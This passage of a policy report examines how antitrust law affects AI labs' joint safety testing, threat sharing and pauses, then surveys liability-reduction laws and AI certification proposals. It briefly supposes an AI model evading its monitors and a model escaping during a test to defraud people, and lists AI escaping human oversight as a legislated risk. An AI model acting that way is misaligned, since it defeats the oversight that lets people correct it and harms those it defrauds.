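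The AI Infrastructure Alliance has also registered, and the Department of Justice published a notice about it in December 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety, does not appear to have filed. It announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025 (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). A written agreement like this could support a filing, but the deadline for filing it had passed by about the end of June 2025, so the members would probably have to sign a new one.

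### Testing models together

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. A registered venture could do the same. The NCRPA's listed purposes include "experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts", which describes a safety evaluation well. They also include testing "models", although Congress presumably meant physical models when it wrote the list in 1984. Another listed purpose, testing connected with production, covers only what the venture itself produces, so it would not help two companies that test each other's commercial products.

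Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover labs that exchange benchmarks or jointly design methods for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Work on unreleased models is riskier because a tester might work out when a rival plans to launch. The Act allows competitors to exchange marketing information only where the venture reasonably requires it. Testers need access to the model but rarely need its price or launch date, so a careful agreement could exclude both from what labs share.

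The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the marketing of the participants' own products, such as a promise between two labs not to release any model that fails a test. The labs stay within the definition if each reads the test results and decides for itself whether to release its model.

The labs would also need a written agreement to file. Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason provision protects only someone "making or performing a contract". Engineers at rival labs who exchange information informally get neither the benefit of filing nor the protection of that provision.

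### Sharing information about threats

AI developers might want to share information to detect distillation, in which a lab collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them, cheaply copying some of the rival's abilities. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Chinese labs were doing this on an industrial scale, according to Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* in Just Security. No single company sees the whole pattern, so to detect it, the companies would need to compare suspicious accounts, network addresses, patterns of use, and prompts scrambled so that they can be matched without being read.

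The NCRPA allows a venture to collect, exchange and analyze "research or production information". A report on how a model evaded its monitors clearly qualifies as research information. It is less clear whether details of a suspicious account qualify, since they look more like customer records. The venture's members could argue that they are systematically studying an attack and reasonably need the records to do it. That reading of the Act is sensible but untested.

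As with testing, acting jointly causes more difficulty than sharing information. If the labs agree to cut off the same accounts, they restrict the services each provides, which the definition excludes. A customer whom they all wrongly blocked could seek treble damages. The labs would be safer circulating a warning and letting each company decide whom to block.

### Agreeing to pause

An agreement to pause AI development fits the Act worst. If the leading labs agreed to stop training more capable models for six months, they would be restricting each other's research. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict a member's "other research and development activities" unless the restriction is reasonably required to prevent misuse of proprietary information, which would not be the reason for the pause. The definition also excludes restrictions on what members produce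 outside the venture, even if the venture needs them. If the labs also agreed to delay releases, the exclusion for marketing would apply too. A pause would therefore get neither single damages nor a guarantee of the rule of reason, even if the labs filed a notification.

The one narrow exception is that a joint venture may limit its own production. If several labs pooled their most advanced training in a single project, they could agree to halt that project. They still could not agree to halt their separate projects, which is what people usually mean by a pause.

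Ordinary antitrust law governs any other pause, and the risk depends on how the labs arrange it, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. There are four versions:

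- **Voluntary pausing.** Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure. The antitrust risk is low because there is no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement.** The labs sign a contract to pause. A court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, which is usually illegal per se.
- **A mutual auditor.** Each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still stops another company's work.
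- **A legal requirement.** A statute or regulation orders the pause, and labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Felstead suggests that the mutual auditor might qualify as a standards body under the 2004 Act. Even if it did, only the auditor's liability would be limited to single damages, because Congress excluded participating companies from that protection.

To trust each other to keep to a pause, rival labs will want written commitments, verification and penalties for cheating. These terms also make the pause easier to attack in court, because a plaintiff could use all of them to prove that an agreement existed.

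Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, so a pause might be judged under the rule of reason, but the labs could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy, because Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because the worst harms would fall on people who never bought the product, but a lab's lawyer could not promise that a judge would accept it.

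A lawsuit has already raised the issue. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California on behalf of paying users nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down together and that subscribers will get less for their money. They do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

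*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs must prove that these statements amounted to an agreement, since companies may lawfully announce similar views. If they do, the NCRPA will not reduce the damages.

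The damages could be large. Suppose 30 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a six-month pause made the service worth 10 percent less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $360 million, which the court would treble to $1.08 billion. The subscribers' hardest task would be proving the 10 percent, because it depends on how good the unbuilt models would have been.

### Whether antitrust fears hold back safety work

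Felstead argues more broadly that legal uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. Labs are racing, so one that spends longer on safety risks losing ground to those that do not. They could reduce that pressure by testing models together, sharing incident reports or pooling computing power. He concedes that courts would probably uphold most of this under the rule of reason. But a company has to weigh years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general against safety work that may bring in no revenue. Even a small legal risk can therefore lead its lawyers to reject the cooperation.

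There is some direct evidence that antitrust concerns limit cooperation on AI safety. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it at all. His testimony is more specific than anything officials offered Congress in 1984, when they could not name a research venture that antitrust law had stopped. Schnabel and Crane add that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries in off-the-record discussions.

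But these accounts come from companies that would benefit from weaker antitrust rules. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests that they tested only public models because they feared scrutiny, but a company has commercial reasons not to show a rival its unreleased products.

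Others think the companies are exaggerating the problem. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies, and that several existing routes offer some protection (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to protect a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse, and the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

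The skeptics have a stronger case about testing and information sharing than about a pause, which carries real legal risk. Registration looks like an inexpensive way to reduce the legal risk of testing and information sharing. Schnabel and Crane reply that registration will generally be unavailable because formal contracts seldom suit fast-moving research. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may need to call a counterpart the same day.

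That objection is only partly convincing. The labs could sign and register one broad agreement in advance, then let their engineers exchange findings under it. A registered venture can also keep changing its membership for years, as MLCommons has. Scope is a greater difficulty, because a notification has to describe the work with some precision, and a danger nobody foresaw might fall outside it. Startups would also get no protection until they joined. A registered lab would owe less in damages but could still be sued, and the reduction may not be enough to reassure a cautious lawyer.

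*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes remedies that go further than registration. The first is to amend the NCRPA so that a joint venture may restrict output where this demonstrably reduces risk, through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. Courts would judge such a pause under the rule of reason and, if it was registered, award only single damages. Given *Professional Engineers*, the pause might still be illegal, so the amendment would do more to reduce the damages the labs would pay if they lost than to improve their chances of winning. In the subscribers' case, it would cut the award from $1.08 billion to $360 million plus interest.

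He also proposes an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law, and clearer guidance from the government. In the meantime, labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. Felstead suspects that they have not done so because the department might decline to state its enforcement intentions, which would leave them more exposed. Schnabel and Crane add that a review often takes months.

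### The missing federal guidelines

From 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on how they would assess collaborations between competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how courts applied the Sherman Act. Berger, a lawyer at Steptoe, reports that Andrew Ferguson, who dissented and later became the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

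The leading AI labs may have lost less than that suggests. The guidelines presumed a collaboration lawful if its members held no more than 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead doubts that either test would have helped the largest labs, which have few close rivals. One useful assurance in the guidelines was that the agencies would apply the rule of reason to restrictions reasonably necessary for a beneficial collaboration.

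On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. Their examples included joint licensing, algorithmic pricing, and information and data sharing, according to the Department of Justice. Comments were due by April 24 (DLA Piper, 2026).

Several commenters asked for guidance on AI security, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, which work on security, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which usually opposes regulation. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute made similar requests, as did the Law Reform Institute, through which Schnabel and Crane had drafted their own AI exemption. Schnabel and Crane compiled this list, so it shows that support came from different political directions but is little evidence of how many commenters disagreed.

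The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by early August. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still asked contributors whether existing law could allow a coordinated slowdown or companies needed special protection.

New guidelines could make a government lawsuit less likely, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or the states and could not change the damages multiplier. Earlier guidance on cybersecurity had limited effect. In April 2014 the agencies declared that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but companies remained uncertain. Twenty months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempted such sharing from antitrust law.

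### The 2026 collaboration bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar exemption for AI on July 23, 2026, alongside a House version from Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six kinds of risk:

- Theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where it seriously threatens national security.
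- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- AI that substantially escapes human oversight or control.
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
- Unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Developers could share information and assistance on these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce them, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction. The bill would therefore protect joint pauses, which the NCRPA does not, but only for security risks, so it would not cover labs that paused together because their chatbots were giving teenagers harmful advice.

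The bill exempts conduct instead of reducing damages. If the companies in the earlier example qualified, the subscribers would get nothing for their $360 million loss; otherwise, the companies would owe the full $1.08 billion. To qualify, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk, and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct served any other purpose. Plaintiffs would surely point out that a pause also helps any company that has fallen behind. The companies might not learn whether they qualified until late in the lawsuit, much as a leniency applicant has to wait for a judge to assess its cooperation.

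The bill also requires companies that receive information to have reasonable internal controls on its use for other purposes. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a collaboration that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, even if the companies had proved their good faith. The exemption for sharing information does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but the bill does not state the same limits for agreed delays. The exclusive-purpose test is therefore the main protection against a cartel presented as a safety pause.

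Notices under the bill would also be secret, whereas the government publishes the members and general plans of every venture registered under the NCRPA. A practical reason for secrecy is that a notice might describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. But customers might then never learn of an agreement that had cost them money, and openness is one of the better reasons for treating a joint venture leniently.

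As of late July, the House bill had nine cosponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats (AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026)). Neither chamber appears to have acted on it by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The 2015 cybersecurity law on which it is modeled could also lapse, because that law was running on a temporary extension due to expire in December (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (2026)).

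The NCRPA and the bill deal only with harm to competition, so neither would reduce an award for injuries that a model causes. Joint tests could even help an injured plaintiff's case if the records showed that the labs had missed a warning. The NCRPA keeps a venture's filing confidential, but it does not protect the test results in the labs' own files.

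## Laws outside antitrust that reduce damages for certified or disclosed conduct

Some American laws outside antitrust reduce damages for businesses that follow a recognized security standard, sell anti-terrorism technology that the government has reviewed, or report their own fraud against the government. These laws come closer to taking product safety into account than the antitrust statutes, which don't consider it at all. Only the fraud law reduces a fixed multiplier. The others bar punitive damages, and the anti-terrorism law also caps compensation.

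### Data breaches in Connecticut and Texas

Since October 2021, Connecticut has barred punitive damages in some lawsuits over stolen personal data. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021) covers tort claims that a business's poor security led to a breach. To qualify for this protection, the business must have written, maintained and followed a security program that conforms to a recognized framework. Victims can still recover their actual losses, and the state can still take enforcement action.

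Texas followed in 2025 with a law for smaller businesses, the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025). Its sponsor argued that small companies are the most vulnerable to attack because they lack money, staff and expertise, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The Workplace Privacy Report notes that plaintiffs' lawyers have begun suing small and midsize businesses over breaches that affected relatively few people.

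Connecticut and Texas both accept the main frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's security assessment for cloud services, the Center for Internet Security's controls, and the ISO/IEC 27000 international standards. Texas also accepts several more, including SOC 2, and "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry", which leaves room for dispute over what qualifies. A Connecticut hospital can qualify by meeting federal health-data rules instead of a general framework, while the Texas law appears to require both.

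The two laws also differ on other points:

| | Connecticut | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Fewer than 250 employees |
| Gross negligence | Punitive damages remain available | No exception |
| Who proves compliance | The law does not say | The business |
| Time to adopt a revised framework | Six months | One year, or until the framework's own implementation date if that is later |

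Texas's requirements depend on the size of the business. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only simplified measures, such as password policies and staff training. One with 20 to 99 employees needs moderate measures, including the most basic group of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and larger businesses must meet a full framework. But another clause in the same list appears to require every business to conform to a framework. A court may have to decide whether a business with fewer than 20 employees qualifies for the law's protection if it takes only the simplified measures.

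Connecticut's protection from punitive damages is a very small reward because of its exception for gross negligence. The protection doesn't apply when gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct caused the security failure, and punitive damages usually require at least gross negligence. The law therefore removes punitive damages mainly in cases where the victim was unlikely to get them.

Texas offers more protection. Suppose a clinic with 60 employees ignores warnings of an intrusion for weeks, and its patients lose $2 million. A jury that finds gross negligence would add $3 million in exemplary damages, the Texas term for punitive damages. If the clinic shows that it had a qualifying program in place when the breach happened, it owes only the $2 million. The patients would argue that a clinic that ignored its own alarms had not "maintained" its program, and that argument gets stronger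 as the clinic's conduct gets worse.

Under both laws, a business decides for itself whether its security program complies, and a court examines that claim only after a breach and a lawsuit. Some frameworks involve outside checks, such as SOC 2 reports by independent accountants and ISO certification by private bodies. A business could offer these as evidence, but neither state requires them.

The lack of any registration also makes the laws hard to evaluate. To find out whether they reduced breaches, a researcher would first have to identify which businesses had adopted a framework, and then separate those that did so for the legal protection from those whose customers or insurers had insisted on it. The Texas law applies only from September 2025, so there has been little time for a breach to lead to a lawsuit and a verdict.

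Ohio and Utah passed similar laws before Connecticut did, as Hogan Lovells' *Hold the Punitive Damages* notes. Their laws give a complying business an affirmative defense, so a victim who would lose only punitive damages in Connecticut could lose the whole claim in Ohio or Utah.

### Government review under the SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that companies would not sell anti-terrorism technology if one failure could bankrupt them. In 2002 it passed the SAFETY Act, which limits the liability of sellers whose technology the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved. "Technology" includes services, so security guard services can qualify.

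DHS gives two main levels of approval. For designation, a seller must show through operational testing or past use that its technology is effective, according to DHS's *Designations*. The United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) lists other criteria for DHS to consider, including the size of the seller's potential liability and the likelihood that the technology will stay off the market without protection. Joint ventures seeking the NCRPA's damages limit do not have to address that last criterion. A technology still in development can receive a more limited designation while the seller tests it.

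For certification, the higher level, DHS must conduct a "comprehensive review" of the design and decide whether the technology will perform as intended, match the seller's specifications and be safe to use. The seller carries out the safety and hazard analyses and gives them to DHS. Of the procedures in these laws, this review most resembles a safety audit, although the government relies partly on the seller's own tests.

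Designation gives the seller several protections in lawsuits arising from an act of terrorism:

- Victims cannot recover punitive damages or interest for the period before judgment.
- Victims can recover for pain and suffering only if they were physically harmed, and the seller pays only its own share of responsibility for it.
- The court subtracts whatever victims receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.
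- The seller's total liability cannot exceed the insurance that DHS requires it to carry.

The last protection, the cap on liability, matters most. Suppose DHS requires a scanner company to carry $50 million of insurance, and the scanner misses a bomb. The victims can collect at most $50 million from the company, even if it would otherwise owe them $400 million. In return for the cap, they have an insured defendant that can pay at least part of the claim, whereas an uninsured startup might have paid almost nothing.

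DHS cannot require more insurance than the world market offers at prices that would not "unreasonably distort" the price of the technology. The liability cap therefore depends on what insurers will sell rather than on how much harm a failure could do, so victims are likely to bear a larger share of the loss in a larger disaster.

Certification can remove even the capped liability. A certified seller is presumed to qualify for the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. The seller can use the defense even if its customer was a private stadium. Victims can defeat the presumption only by proving that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS, so proving that an honest safety analysis was careless would not be enough.

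Approval normally lasts five years and is renewable. Anything the seller deploys during that time remains protected for as long as it stays in use, so a scanner that a stadium installs in the fourth year may still be protected in the fifteenth. By then it may face weapons that nobody considered in the original review.

Many companies have wanted this protection. DHS has approved more than 1,000 technologies (ExecutiveGov, *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*), including 75 in 2025 (UAS Vision, *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*). Most of the stadiums that hosted the 2026 World Cup had active protection. Recent approvals on DHS's list include an X-ray system for vehicles, high-security fencing and the security program at the Chicago White Sox's ballpark.

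These approvals show that sellers value the protection, but not that it produced better security. Without it, some companies would very likely still have sold strong fences, and major-league ballparks would very likely still have had guards. Terrorist attacks on protected sites are also too rare for a count of attacks to show whether the approved technology works better. The application process might still have improved some products, since sellers have to document and test them. To find out, a researcher would need to compare products before and after review, or approved products with similar ones whose sellers never applied.

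AI products can already qualify for SAFETY Act designation. DHS has designated two weapons-detection systems from Evolv Technology, including an AI-powered bag scanner (SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express*). But the seller must have designed, modified or acquired the technology for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. A general-purpose chatbot would not meet that test, even if terrorists misused it, but a filter that a developer built solely to stop a chatbot from helping with biological weapons might.

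### The Las Vegas dispute

On October 1, 2017, a gunman fired from the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into the crowd at a country music festival and killed 58 people that night. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival grounds. Contemporary Services Corporation, which provided security at the festival, held a SAFETY Act certification, but MGM did not. In 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that the Act barred their claims against it and seeking no money from them.

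MGM's argument had some basis in DHS's regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Litigation management*, victims may sue only the seller of an approved technology, not its buyers or users, over how the technology performed. MGM was a customer of the certified security company. If the rule protected MGM and the certification protected the company, victims might have had nobody to sue.

The victims had two good replies. First, many of them blamed the hotel, where the gunman had spent days bringing in weapons, and DHS had certified only the security company's services. Second, the Act applies only to what the Secretary of Homeland Security determines is an "act of terrorism", and the Secretary had not made that finding about the shooting. The Secretary arguably could have, because the statute requires an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States and uses weapons or methods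 intended to cause mass injury or loss, but does not mention a political motive.

The courts never resolved the dispute, because MGM agreed in 2019 to a settlement of up to $800 million. The episode exposed a weakness in the Act. A seller can pass DHS's review years before an attack and still not know whether the protection will apply until an official classifies the attack, when political pressure is greatest.

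### Self-disclosure under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act imposes treble damages on anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An AI developer that lied about its safety tests to get paid under a federal contract could already face treble damages.

A court may reduce the award to double damages, but no lower, if the company meets three conditions in the U.S. Code:

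- It tells the responsible federal officials everything it knows about the violation within 30 days of first learning of it.
- It cooperates fully with any government investigation.
- When it comes forward, nobody has begun a criminal, civil or administrative case over the violation, and it does not know of any investigation.

Whistleblowers may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, typically 15 to 30 percent. They file in secret, so an employee's lawsuit could already have disqualified a company that believed it was reporting first. The law also has no equivalent of the marker that holds a leniency applicant's place while it investigates, so a contractor that spends two months checking whether its bills were false misses the deadline.

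The oil company Kerr-McGee failed to qualify for reduced damages because it had told the wrong agency. Bobby Maxwell, a government auditor, accused it of underpaying royalties on federal leases, and a jury put the loss at $7.56 million. Kerr-McGee argued that it had given all the relevant information to the agency that collected the royalties. Judge Marcia Krieger of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado held in *Maxwell v. Kerr-McGee Chem Wrld, et al* (2010) that a defendant must prove it met every condition, and that the disclosure must go to the Justice Department. Otherwise, companies could claim the reduction merely because the evidence of their fraud was somewhere in paperwork they had already filed. Kerr-McGee owed $22.67 million, about $7.56 million more than it would have owed with double damages.

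The royalty agency thought Kerr-McGee had paid correctly and said so publicly even after the verdict. A discount for prompt disclosure can influence only companies that recognize their own violation, and a company in Kerr-McGee's position sees nothing to disclose.

Courts have rarely granted the reduction. Krieger found little published authority on it 24 years after Congress enacted it, and none on the details. *Fixing the False Claims Act* (Hutt, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2013) also says that courts almost never rely on the provision. The paper, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites cases in which defendants had held back information, missed the deadline or come forward only after learning of an investigation. However, companies that disclose promptly usually settle, so court decisions are weak evidence of how many meet the conditions.

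### What disclosure earns in settlements

The Justice Department's 2019 guidelines, in *Commercial Litigation*, let its lawyers decide how much to reduce the damages multiplier in a settlement when a company discloses violations, cooperates or fixes the cause. A company that helps only partly can still get a smaller reduction, whereas ACPERA's test of cooperation is all-or-nothing. The government must still recover its full loss, including interest, the cost of the investigation and the whistleblower's share. The guidelines do not guarantee any particular discount, and a company cannot enforce them in court.

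The statutory discount is worth little because most companies that settle already pay double damages or less. NYU Compliance & Enforcement published an analysis of 89 settlements in which the multiplier could be calculated. The average multiplier was 1.78, and 78 of the 89 settlements were at or below double damages. A contractor that discloses its fraud in return for double damages could therefore pay more than one that waits for the government to find it and then settles.

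Individual settlements vary widely. Consolidated Nuclear Security billed the Energy Department for hours its technicians did not work, disclosed the problem, and settled in 2024 for about 1.1 times the loss (LexBlog's *False Claims Act Settlement Illustrates Value of Disclosure and Cooperation* (2024)). GE Aerospace also reported its own conduct but paid 1.75 times the loss, almost exactly the average. Its settlement agreement did not explain what the company had done to earn credit, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cash or Credit?* (2023).

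Jacob Elberg studied these settlements and found no visible benefit from disclosure or cooperation. In a piece for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Elberg wrote that several defense lawyers had told him this matched their experience and was one reason they rarely advised clients to come forward. A benefit could still exist, because companies that disclose may differ from those that do not. If they report more serious fraud, for example, they could be getting discounts that don't show up in the data. Even so, a reward that lawyers cannot see in the data is unlikely to change their advice.

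The discount for disclosure has to be larger when a contractor is less likely to be caught. Suppose a contractor has overbilled by $10 million and would settle for double damages, or $20 million, if caught. If disclosure also costs $20 million, the contractor expects to lose money by coming forward unless it is certain to be caught. If disclosure lowers the multiplier to 1.1, the contractor pays $11 million, which is less than the expected cost of staying silent once the chance of getting caught exceeds 55 percent. This calculation leaves out criminal charges and the loss of future federal contracts, which may matter more to a company that depends on government work.

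Whistleblowers raise the chance of getting caught. They filed a record 1,297 lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The same document mentions only "several settlements" in which cooperation reduced penalties or multipliers. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes 23 noteworthy health care settlements from the first half of 2026. Its summaries mention self-disclosure in three and other cooperation in three more.

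### How many companies came forward

The Defense Department started a separate voluntary disclosure program for its contractors in 1986. By September 1994, 138 of the more than 32,000 contractors had made 325 disclosures, according to GAO's *DOD Procurement*. Large companies were far more likely to take part, and 48 of the top 100 contractors made about two-thirds of the disclosures. They may have had more to report, or better internal systems for finding it. The government recovered less than $100,000 in 63 percent of cases, and they took an average of 2.8 years to close across the program.

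Federal contractors must now report credible evidence of certain crimes and significant overpayments, and the Defense Department phased out its voluntary disclosure program in 2008. The Justice Department does not count legally required disclosures as cooperation, so a contractor may get little credit for making one.

Health care companies have a clearer offer, because the Department of Health and Human Services typically charges those that report themselves 1.5 times the loss. Its program recovered more than $280 million between 1998 and 2013. Hutt and colleagues present this as a success, but the total is less than half a percent of the $60 billion that, by the department's estimate, which they also cite, Medicare loses to fraud each year. The recoveries also don't show whether companies committed less fraud afterwards, or whether the multiplier led them to report. A company may report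 an old violation because a new compliance officer found it.

### A proposed discount for certified compliance

Hutt and colleagues proposed tying the multiplier to an outside audit. Independent organizations would write detailed compliance standards for each industry. A company that wanted the benefits would hire an independent accreditor to review its program and recertify it periodically. Participation would be voluntary, and a company without a certificate would remain under the existing rules.

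A certified company would pay treble damages only if it had specifically intended to defraud the government. It would pay double damages if it had known of the false claim or been reckless, and at most 1.5 times the loss if it had disclosed the violation and cooperated. On a $10 million loss caused by recklessness, certification would save the company $10 million, and disclosure and cooperation would save it at least another $5 million. The parties would still have to litigate what the company intended.

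The proposal has a conflict of interest because the company would choose and pay its own accreditor, and an accreditor that failed too many clients would lose business. The proposal would also require courts to dismiss a whistleblower's case if the employee had not reported the problem inside the company at least 180 days before suing. Honest companies would have time to investigate and disclose, but dishonest ones would also get six months' warning. The rule would also weaken the threat of whistleblower suits, one of the main reasons to disclose.

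Hutt and colleagues estimate that a 20 percent reduction in fraud would save the government more than $12 billion a year, but the 20 percent is an assumption. Their evidence that compliance programs work comes largely from an ethics organization's conclusions and surveys. One survey found that 93 percent of employees who saw misconduct were likely to report it where executives focused on ethics, compared with 54 percent elsewhere. This difference may reflect the executives more than the program, and an accreditor can inspect a hotline and a training manual far more easily than it can judge executives' sincerity.

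## AI bills and proposals that trade liability for audits or safety reports

Several bills and policy papers would reward AI developers for passing audits or publishing safety reports. Most would excuse a qualifying developer from paying any damages for certain kinds of harm, unless its conduct was worse than careless. None offers a smaller damages multiplier.

### Ball's plan for licensed certifiers

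*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part and which certifier to use. The certifier would audit each developer once a year, and the commission would periodically review the certifiers.

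A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to defraud pensioners of $10 million and then disappears. The pensioners could not bring a tort claim against the developer for carelessly leaving out a safeguard that would have stopped the fraud. The developer would remain liable for its own use of its models, for example if one escaped during a test and began defrauding people. Statutes on matters such as consumer protection and civil rights would still apply.

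Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Intelligence plays a part in everything people do, so Ball sees no clear limit to the misuse that a court might find a developer should have foreseen. Ball also objects that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, that plaintiffs sue the richest defendant, and that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims.

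The telephone comparison is not entirely convincing, because a developer can monitor for illicit requests and make its safeguards harder to defeat. Ball lists both among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. Under the plan, the annual audit would have to provide much of the incentive that the threat of a lawsuit provides now. The figure for victims' share of the money also supports a different reform, a compensation fund. Ball contrasts that figure with the federal vaccine injury program, which passes on about 85 percent. But the plan includes no such fund, so the pensioners would go from receiving half of what the developer paid to receiving nothing.

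Ball also suggests softer versions, such as limiting the protection to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, developers could have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that the court assumes the developer was careful until the victim shows otherwise. The same presumption could instead replace immunity and apply to every tort claim. Ball thinks some developers might then decline to take part. If so, a legislature that wants to leave victims with a claim may struggle to find a reward that developers value.

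### How California dropped the immunity

California's SB 813 began as a similar but broader plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, in which the state attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The defense would apply whether or not a customer had misused the product, and it would also protect companies that only used the product.

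In the committee's example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue either the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to check a certified product for dangers, because knowing about a danger could help a victim prove intent.

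The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) covers that version. The presumption would have helped developers little, because a victim could overcome it with contrary evidence, and someone who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway.

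By June 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will designate expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Hiring one is optional and gives a developer no immunity.

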